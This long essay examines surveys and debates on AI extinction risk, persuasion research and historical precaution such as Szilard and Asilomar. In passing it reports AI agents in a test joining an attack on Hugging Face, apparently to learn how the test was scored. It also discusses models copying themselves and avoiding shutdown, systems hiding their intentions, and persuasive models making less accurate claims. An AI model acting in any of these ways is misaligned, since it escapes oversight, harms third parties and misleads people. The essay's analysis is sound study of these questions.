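Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control is twice as high, at 10% rather than 5%. The difference between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance, but it doubles the median, presumably because so many people answer in round numbers.

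This also affects how to read the 2024 survey. The median for the general question rose from 5% to 10%, but that doesn't mean researchers had become twice as worried. With the three extinction questions combined, the share who gave at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%, and the mean for the general question rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The mean was more sensitive to the format of the question. It was only 9% when people divided 100% among five outcomes, even though they were asked to assume that very capable AI would exist. That assumption should, if anything, have made disaster seem more likely.

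Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea of such a threat. The objection has some merit. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. But someone can think extinction is 10% likely and still worry more about fake videos, which she sees every week. She can also still answer 0%, even if a question about extinction puts the idea into her head.

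"Catastrophe" also has different meanings in different surveys. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. The examples of such outcomes included a loss of more than $100 billion, which humanity would easily survive. A headline about a "10% risk of AI catastrophe" could describe either this result or the one from AI Impacts.

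The wording would matter much less if people had firm opinions on these questions. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Many of the others probably worked out their answers as they read the questions, so their numbers are first impressions from people who know how AI works. Many would probably have given different numbers if the questions had been worded differently.

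### Does knowing more make researchers worry?

Researchers who haven't thought about the risks might become more worried if they did. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for a link between what AI experts know about safety research and how concerned they are. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 responded. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 contacts from LinkedIn, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study.

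Field asked experts how well they knew certain terms. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that intelligent systems tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is. Another term was "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of the experts who knew that term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

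Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. For example, a researcher who thinks an off switch is enough may not have considered that a capable system could try to stop anyone from using it.

But concern could also lead to knowledge, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary than people who think the worry is silly. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but we don't take that as evidence for astrology. A sceptic could also point out that the safety researchers in Field's sample knew somewhat less about the harder parts of ordinary machine learning than their colleagues did.

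The survey can't separate these explanations. Field calls the link strong, but the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Much of the correlation could come from the safety researchers, who were about 9% of the sample. They knew the terms, and on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 while academics averaged 3.27. A small group that differs this much from everyone else can create a correlation even if knowledge and concern are unrelated among the rest.

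Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings had no clear effect on people's opinions. This is only slight evidence against the idea that knowledge produces concern, since a few minutes of reading teaches people little and only 87 people got past that part of the survey. A better test would give a random half of a large group a proper course on AI safety and compare the two halves' views six months later.

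### The people who did not answer

Field warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been keener to reply. The same worry applies to AI Impacts, since about 85% of the people it contacted in 2023 and 90% in 2024 didn't take part. One can work out how much this could matter. Suppose researchers who give extinction at least a 10% chance are r times as likely to reply as the others. Then:

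true odds = odds among respondents / r

In 2023, 47% of those who got the general question gave at least 10%, which is odds of about 0.89.

| How many times as likely worried researchers are to reply | Their true share of the field |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 10% |

So a moderate bias would change the result a good deal, but only a very large one would mean that the worried researchers are a small minority.

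Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gives several reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to doubt that the bias is so large. The invitation said that the survey was about the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit when extinction came up. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of very capable AI, the median estimate of the risk was still 5%.

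That last check is the most persuasive, but it can't detect people who recognised the organisers and deleted the email because they think the whole subject is nonsense, since they aren't in any group of respondents. Grace knows of a few such cases. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might be about 10% of those who didn't reply, though she thinks that unlikely. Their absence and the eagerness of safety researchers to take part both make the reported risk too high.

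People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply expected AI sooner and gave higher risks. A survey with more of them would have found earlier dates and higher risks. Women were also less likely to reply, but those who did thought extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were less likely, so a survey with more women would have found somewhat lower chances of both.

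Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Company leaders expect faster progress than most experts do, so the survey's forecast dates may be too late. The effect on its risk estimates is harder to guess, because some company researchers joined out of fear of AI, while others would be unlikely to work there if they thought AI would probably kill them.

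The choice of whom to survey can matter even more than which of them reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, since those who expect little from a technology seldom make a career of it. This would make the forecast dates too early. Self-selection is extreme among people who attend an event about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gave attendees at a Harvard event an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, and their median answer before the event began was between 40% and 60%.

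Earlier surveyors knew that people who doubt the value of such surveys might not respond. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reprint the letter they sent to the hundred most cited people in AI. In it, they asked recipients to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But they also said that the results were for Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and this may have put off the same people.

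A survey that asks for a percentage has no good way to record the view that nobody can give one. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*. Three mathematics professors put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 60 to 80%, some respondents thought it was low, and others said too little was known to estimate it. In a larger survey that asked for a percentage, people in the last group would have to make up a number or leave the question blank, and the median would not reflect their view in either case.

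### What a median of 5% or 10% means

These surveys refute the claim that only a few eccentrics in the field take extinction seriously. Even if worried researchers were four times as likely to reply as others, nearly a fifth of the field would put the risk at 10% or more. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports similar concern in a small poll by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century.

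How much this should change a reader's view depends on why she held it. If she put the risk near zero because she believed people who build AI aren't worried, she now needs a different reason to keep her estimate that low. If she already assumed they were divided, she has learned very little. A new technology this powerful would probably alarm many of its makers whether or not it was dangerous, so their concern is modest evidence that it is.

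The surveys measure opinion quite precisely, but they haven't measured the risk itself. The 1,321 answers to the general question in 2023 averaged 16.2%, and Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives their standard deviation as 23 percentage points. The sampling error of the average is therefore only about 1.2 points either way. But this describes how close the average is to what a larger number of similar respondents would say, and they could all be wrong.

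The average of many guesses at the number of sweets in a jar can be very accurate, because everyone can see the jar and their mistakes partly cancel out. Researchers estimating the chance of extinction have nothing comparable to look at. They have also read many of the same papers and news stories, and any mistakes they share won't cancel out.

Asking a chatbot cannot confirm the result. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published polls of experts. Noah Smith took it as a good sign that his AI models went no higher than 10%, but they may have been repeating the surveys.

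The median forecast is also not enough to decide what to do. In the 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said that faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower, and 29% chose the current speed. They agreed more about safety research, which 72% wanted society to prioritize more. Grace suggests treating the forecasts as rough estimates and studying the risk seriously instead of acting on the exact numbers.

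The spread of answers is more useful than the median for comparing Hubinger with LeCun. The middle 90% of the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%, so neither an estimate near zero nor one of 10% is unusual among AI researchers. But Hubinger was talking about extinction within a decade, while the general question set no deadline and also counted humanity's permanent loss of power. A researcher could therefore answer 10% and still think Hubinger's claim far too high.

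## What debate and persuasion do to beliefs

Some researchers put the risk of extinction near 0%, and others put it at 70%. Comparing their reasons might bring their estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice, first in its 2022 tournament and then in a smaller project meant to answer the tournament's critics.

### Paying people to persuade

The tournament paid participants for persuasive arguments, which gave them a reason to explain themselves to people who disagreed. Experts and superforecasters still disagreed at the end, most of all about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%.

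Readers of the results blamed the quality of the debate. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other topics. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted that he had forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI progress was mostly hype, so he wasn't prepared to argue with them. Another participant noticed that his team wrote fewer messages over the months. If these critics were right, a better debate should have brought the two sides closer.

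### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the better debate, which they held in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

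Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions whose answers might change their minds. The sceptics also read the case for AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
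|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The odds implied by the two medians differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and about 210 at the end. Even this small change owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of a disputed point, how often other species had died out after humans appeared. People with extreme estimates also tend to give slightly less extreme ones when asked again, whether or not they have heard a good argument.

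### What a crux is worth

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and careful ones on four. For each, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the risk if it did.

A good crux must be able to change her estimate a lot, and its answer must also be uncertain, since she learns little from an answer she already expects. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two in one measure. A person's uncertainty about a claim with probability p is:

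H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Like p × (1 − p), the measure in the test for moods, it is highest at 50%. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, the value of the crux is her uncertainty now minus the uncertainty she can expect to have once she knows the answer:

value = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. Learning the answer would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for the question that would most reduce each participant's uncertainty, and the median reduction was about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

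Some events would alarm people but make poor cruxes because hardly anyone expects them. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the sceptics gave this only about a 0.25% chance.

A related measure estimates how much closer the answer to a question would bring two people's views. The best crux on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. The pair with the typical result were Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9% (both names are aliases).

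| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thinks a positive finding is 15% likely, and Yael thinks it is 31.5% likely. The geometric mean of their odds gives 22%. The gap between them would be 30.3 points after a positive finding and 19.2 points after a negative one, so their expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. That is about one point smaller than their current gap. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues used, resolving the crux would be expected to close 5.35% of the gap. All of the expected narrowing comes from the case in which testers don't find the abilities and Yael becomes less worried. If testers did find them, the two would disagree more than before.

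### Why they still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations. The first, suggested by critics, was that the two sides had not understood each other. A final survey asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and their summaries of the other side's arguments mostly matched that side's own. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's views left out that group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Some misunderstanding may have remained, but it is hard to believe that it explains a 200-fold difference.

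The groups did not disagree mainly about the next few years. Learning the answer to any single question about events before 2030 would not close much of the gap between them, although the participants never estimated the effect of several surprises together. Some popular questions, including whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year, had no value for the median member of either group. Participants also disagreed about whether explosive growth would be a reason to worry. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of them would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their minds.

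Expectations about the long run mattered more. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought AI would struggle with physical work and some important tasks would still need people. They also saw a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

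The groups nearly agreed on how likely AI was to cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad in the next thousand years.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't add up because each figure is a separate median.) This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the list mixes very different outcomes. Someone who expects a dictator to use AI to make people miserable and someone who expects AI to kill everyone can both answer 30%. On whether AI would deliberately cause extinction before 2100, the medians were 12% and 0.02%.

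The last explanation was that the two groups had different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. One commenter suggested that they had to rely on such arguments, since anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that an argument that doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough.

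That reply has some merit, but it applies to both sides. The sceptics' arguments also failed to persuade able listeners, and a good record on short-range questions is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2100. A reader who finds either side's case conclusive has reason to suspect that she has missed something, because people who understood it and had weeks to think about it did not.

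For each group, the most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters raised their estimates to at least 5%, and the concerned group would learn most if well-known safety researchers halved theirs. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the safety researchers halving their estimates said it wouldn't affect them at all. So participants' beliefs depended partly on whom they trusted, and eight weeks of argument did little to change that.

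The project is weaker evidence about how argument affects everyone else, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already been through one debate without being convinced. Scholars who agree on a joint test of their rival theories report more change in their beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey in which about 34% said the work had changed beliefs, 24% said it had not and 41% said it was complicated, often because both theories had become more precise. Those scholars could run an experiment together, but no experiment can yet test predictions about 2100.

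The gap between experts and superforecasters has also persisted. METR (2025) asked both about four extreme events that fast AI progress might bring, and the two groups disagreed strongly about all four.

### The cruxes in October 2026

METR doesn't appear to have announced that any model has all three abilities in the best crux, and the question stays open until the end of 2030. The question's wording may also cause problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noted that one of the detailed criteria could be far harder to meet than the others, because the biggest models run on specialised hardware and the task would take a team of human engineers.

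The answer to another question may be closer to yes. It asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior", and the listed examples include autonomous hacking. In August 2026 METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI then moved to contain them.

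A strict judge could object that containing some agents is different from disabling the system. METR also thought the agents' actions were mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. A sceptic may see that as a sign of a badly designed test, while a worried person may see it as the start of something worse. Rosenberg and colleagues had already pointed out that people who think AI is safe will expect most "yes" answers to be technicalities. Even an undisputed yes would not have reconciled the groups. In 2023 the median concerned participant said her estimate would then be 30%, and the median sceptic said his would be 0.2%.

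### An evening at Harvard

People who are new to the subject change their minds more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an evening in March 2026 at which Nate Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the study's two authors. He spoke for 13 minutes, then the other author questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end.

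About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most gave the same answer twice, but of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate.

| How much they had heard about the topic before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
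| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The study had no control group, such as people who answered twice without hearing the talk, or who heard a sceptic instead. Some attendees may have felt they were expected to give a higher answer. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the rise would look bigger than it was. The row for experts is based on two people.

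The study reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 favoring the hypothesis that answers tended to rise overall over the hypothesis that rises and falls were equally likely. This is strong evidence that opinions in the room moved up, but it is not evidence about AI or about whether those opinions should have moved up.

Newcomers may have moved more because they had more to learn. But a newcomer who reads this study can predict that a similar evening will raise her estimate by about 12 points. If she would expect the same rise whether or not AI was dangerous, then under the averaging rule she shouldn't count it as learning. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, though hearing one speaker for about an hour is little reason to feel surer about a question that divides the experts.

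### Too little weight on advice, too much on confidence

Most experiments on advice find people harder to move than this. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimate and let them revise their own. Participants moved much less than halfway towards the advice. A later meta-analysis of more than a hundred datasets, by Phoebe Bailey and colleagues, found that people moved about 39% of the way on average. When two people are equally good at guessing dates, the midpoint between their estimates is usually the better answer.

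Yaniv and Kleinberger explain that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that an average shift of a third of the way towards the advice can combine two kinds of behaviour. Many people ignore the advice on some questions and take the midpoint on others, so hardly anyone consistently moves a third of the way.

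People also judge advisers by how sure they sound. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), Paul Price and Eric Stone described two imaginary financial advisers who estimated the chance that various shares would rise. One gave more extreme probabilities than his results justified. Participants tended to prefer him to the more moderate adviser and thought he knew more.

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) found the same preference in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for calmly giving a probability or a range. So an expert can honestly say "about 10%, and I could easily be wrong by a factor of three" without necessarily losing her audience.

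Confidence can also hurt a speaker's credibility once people can check his claims. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that mock jurors trusted a confident witness more until he made a mistake. After that, they trusted him less than a witness who had also made a mistake but had been unsure about that point. Someone who is certain that AI will or won't destroy humanity won't be corrected this way for decades, so he can keep the advantage of sounding sure.

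### Persuasive and less accurate

Researchers can study persuasion on a much larger scale with AI systems, because they can change how a system argues and check everything it claims. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people talked with one of 19 language models about political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

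Special training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue up to 27%. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. A listener therefore couldn't tell which model was more truthful from the number of factual claims it made or from how convinced she felt. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people, though, since a model that makes more claims may simply run out of true ones.

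In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. These results measure influence. They don't show that the AI's claims were true, since both champion debaters and chatbots can argue for whichever side they are assigned.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that people who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than people who believed they were debating a human. They may have trusted machines more, or they may have called any strong opponent an AI because losing to a machine was easier to accept. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but neither depends on whether the opponent was right.

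Good evidence can still change minds for the right reasons. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that when an AI answers a person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, the belief weakens substantially and durably, even when the person thinks she is talking to a human. Those conversations can draw on plenty of established facts, such as how a building collapsed. Much less is established about AI and extinction, so the debaters' style can matter more in deciding who wins a debate about it.

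### Three habits for the listener

The newspaper reader can begin by restating a claim without its tone. Suppose a researcher says, "We are sleepwalking into annihilation, and everyone inside knows it." In plain words, one researcher thinks extinction is likely and believes that colleagues agree. He has given no probability, date or evidence, so she can look for those before changing her view. Similarly, "Only a fool would lose sleep over this" means that one person thinks the risk is small. If the plain version affects her view much less than the original did, the difference came from the wording. The plain version should include any probability the speaker gave, since his confidence may be evidence too.

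She can then ask what the speaker would say if the claim were false. Soares leads an institute that has warned about AI for years, and he would very probably have given the same talk even if AI were safe. His giving it is therefore almost no evidence that AI is dangerous, and she has to judge his arguments herself or find someone neutral who can. If a chatbot has been instructed to persuade her, she can test this directly by asking it to argue the opposite. If the second answer is just as convincing, she has learned how well the chatbot argues, and she should return to her earlier credence until she has checked the facts it cited.

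Waiting also helps. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 40% of the change in people's opinions remained a month later. After a powerful talk, a listener could write down the arguments that impressed her and leave her recorded credence alone for a week or two. She could then try explaining the arguments to someone who disagrees, and change her credence only as much as they still seem to justify. The choice of a week is arbitrary, and waiting that long isn't possible when a warning calls for action tomorrow.

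These habits all guard against updating too much, but the experiments on advice suggest that she will often update too little. So she should also write down her own estimate before she hears the expert's. If her estimate is 1%, a careful researcher with no obvious stake says 10%, and she stays at 1%, she has to explain why in writing. "I don't find it convincing" is not enough if she has never studied the subject.

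## When caution is reasonable before a danger is proved

People sometimes have to act on a warning before they know whether it is true. Nuclear physicists faced this problem in 1939, when a few of them saw that uranium might be used to build an enormously powerful bomb. Most physicists had never worried about this, and six years earlier the leading figure in their field had dismissed the idea of getting power from the atom.

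### Ten per cent in 1939

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power by changing one kind of atom into another was talking "moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he stressed that he was referring to the means and knowledge of the time, and Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein agreed with him. His remark was correct about the experiments of 1933, which used far more energy than they released. But he knew how much energy the nucleus held, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

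Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler took power, read about the speech in the newspapers. In his *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalls that an idea then came to him as he crossed a London street. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more atoms, the four neutrons from those could split four more, and so on. After 80 rounds there would be about as many neutrons as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

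Szilard patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Other physicists showed little interest. His first candidate, beryllium, had looked promising only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. In December 1938 he gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that chemists in Germany had split the uranium atom.

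Leo Szilard wanted physicists in Britain, France and America to keep their results from the Germans, and he asked Isidor Rabi to discuss this with Enrico Fermi, who had also started work on chain reactions. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

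Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. A conservative prediction stays close to what people have already observed, and a conservative decision limits the damage if that prediction is wrong. A town's engineer may expect next year's highest flood to reach two metres and still build a five-metre wall. Fermi's estimate of 10% may have been sensible, since nobody had yet shown that splitting uranium released spare neutrons, but it was a poor reason for taking no precautions.

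Testing for the danger took little money or time. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented some radium, and in March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected neutrons from uranium fission in one afternoon. Keeping the result secret was harder, because Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published the same discovery, and Fermi then insisted on publishing too. There was a good case for openness, since secrecy makes it less likely that someone will correct a mistake. That year Fermi and Szilard both wrongly believed that their mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visiting physicist corrected them.

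In 1940 the Columbia physicists withheld Fermi's measurement of how many neutrons graphite absorbs. German physicists made their own measurement, got a misleadingly high figure and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this held them back, but the Columbia physicists gave up almost nothing by withholding one number.

American officials, by contrast, protected themselves from embarrassment and accepted a greater risk that Germany would build a bomb first. By Szilard's account, the head of the government's uranium committee dissolved a group of scientific advisers in June 1940 because several of them were recent immigrants and Congress might investigate if the research came to nothing. Work on uranium in the United States then stopped for six months.

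### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. When colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signers admitted that nobody had demonstrated a danger and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

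About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with safeguards that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The scientists ruled out the most dangerous experiments for the time being. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into detailed rules for the research it funded.

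Researchers then began to gather evidence. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The institutes relaxed the rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only simple precautions.

James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but came to regret it because he saw no evidence of any danger. Because of the rules, a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England in 1978. Berg continued to defend the pause. He thought it had earned the public's trust and allowed the research to go ahead.

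Nobody has traced an epidemic to such an experiment, but that doesn't settle whether the caution was justified. Suppose the scientists of 1974 could reasonably have put the chance of serious harm at 5%. If that figure was right, a pause could be justified and still look unnecessary afterwards 19 times out of 20.

Scientists in 1974 could not have known what decades of safe experiments under looser rules later showed, which is that the danger was small. It is fairer to judge them by what they could have known and by how much research their caution restricted. The pause is easy to defend because it lasted seven months and covered a small share of experiments, but the strict rules are harder to defend for the years after reassuring results had started to come in.

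### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a pause costs 1 unit and the harm it might prevent would cost 100. If the harm is coming, the pause has an even chance of averting it. With p as the probability of the harm, the pause saves p × 0.5 × 100, or 50p, on average. This is more than the cost of 1 when p is above 2%. With cost C, harm H and a chance a that the pause averts the harm, the general rule is:

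pausing pays if p > C / (a × H)

With these numbers, Fermi's 10% would justify a pause five times over. Other numbers can reverse the result.

| Situation | Cost of pausing | Chance that it averts the harm | Pausing pays if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basic case | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Delay also costs lives, worth 4 more units | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| Rivals do not pause | 1 | 5% | 20% |
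| Both | 5 | 5% | never |

The second row matters because AI may speed up medical research. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, warns that fear of self-improving AI could lead governments to ban progress in biomedicine and to ignore the effects on growth and national security. The third row describes a company that stops while its competitors continue. Berg and his colleagues hardly had this problem, because few laboratories had mastered the new methods and most depended on public grants. If the competitors are less careful, a pause could make the harm more likely, and then no value of p would justify pausing.

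A pause only delays the harm unless people use the time to find the danger and fix it. If researchers have a 70% chance of finding the danger during the pause and a 70% chance of fixing it once found, the pause has a 49% chance of averting the harm.

One could also carry on for now and pause only once there is proof. Let w be the chance that a real danger shows itself in time for a pause to work as well as it would today. Someone who waits gains 50 − 1 = 49 units if the danger is real and the proof comes in time, so she gains 49 × p × w on average. Pausing now gains 50p − 1. Pausing now is therefore better if:

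p > 1 / (50 − 49w)

If proof never comes in time, the threshold is still 2%. It rises to about 4% if proof comes in time in half of cases, and to 17% if it does in nine out of ten. If proof always comes in time, one should always wait for it.

Politicians who ask for proof first are therefore relying on a high value of w. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites opponents of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They objected that the bill addressed future risks that nobody had observed. Their objection is reasonable if small accidents will come before large ones. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is consistent with that, since it exposed a problem without killing anyone. But a system that hides its intentions until it can act on them might give no such warning.

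### The precautionary principle

These calculations need a value for p, which people facing deep uncertainty may not have or may not agree on. Governments often appeal to the precautionary principle instead. In the 1992 Rio Declaration they agreed that when damage to the environment could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The declaration doesn't specify how much precaution to take.

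The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) defends a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle*. He starts from the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Anyone who always followed this rule would never cross a road. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases in which four conditions hold, the first three of which he takes from John Rawls:

1. People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
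2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats they consider are realistic, which rules out mere fantasies.

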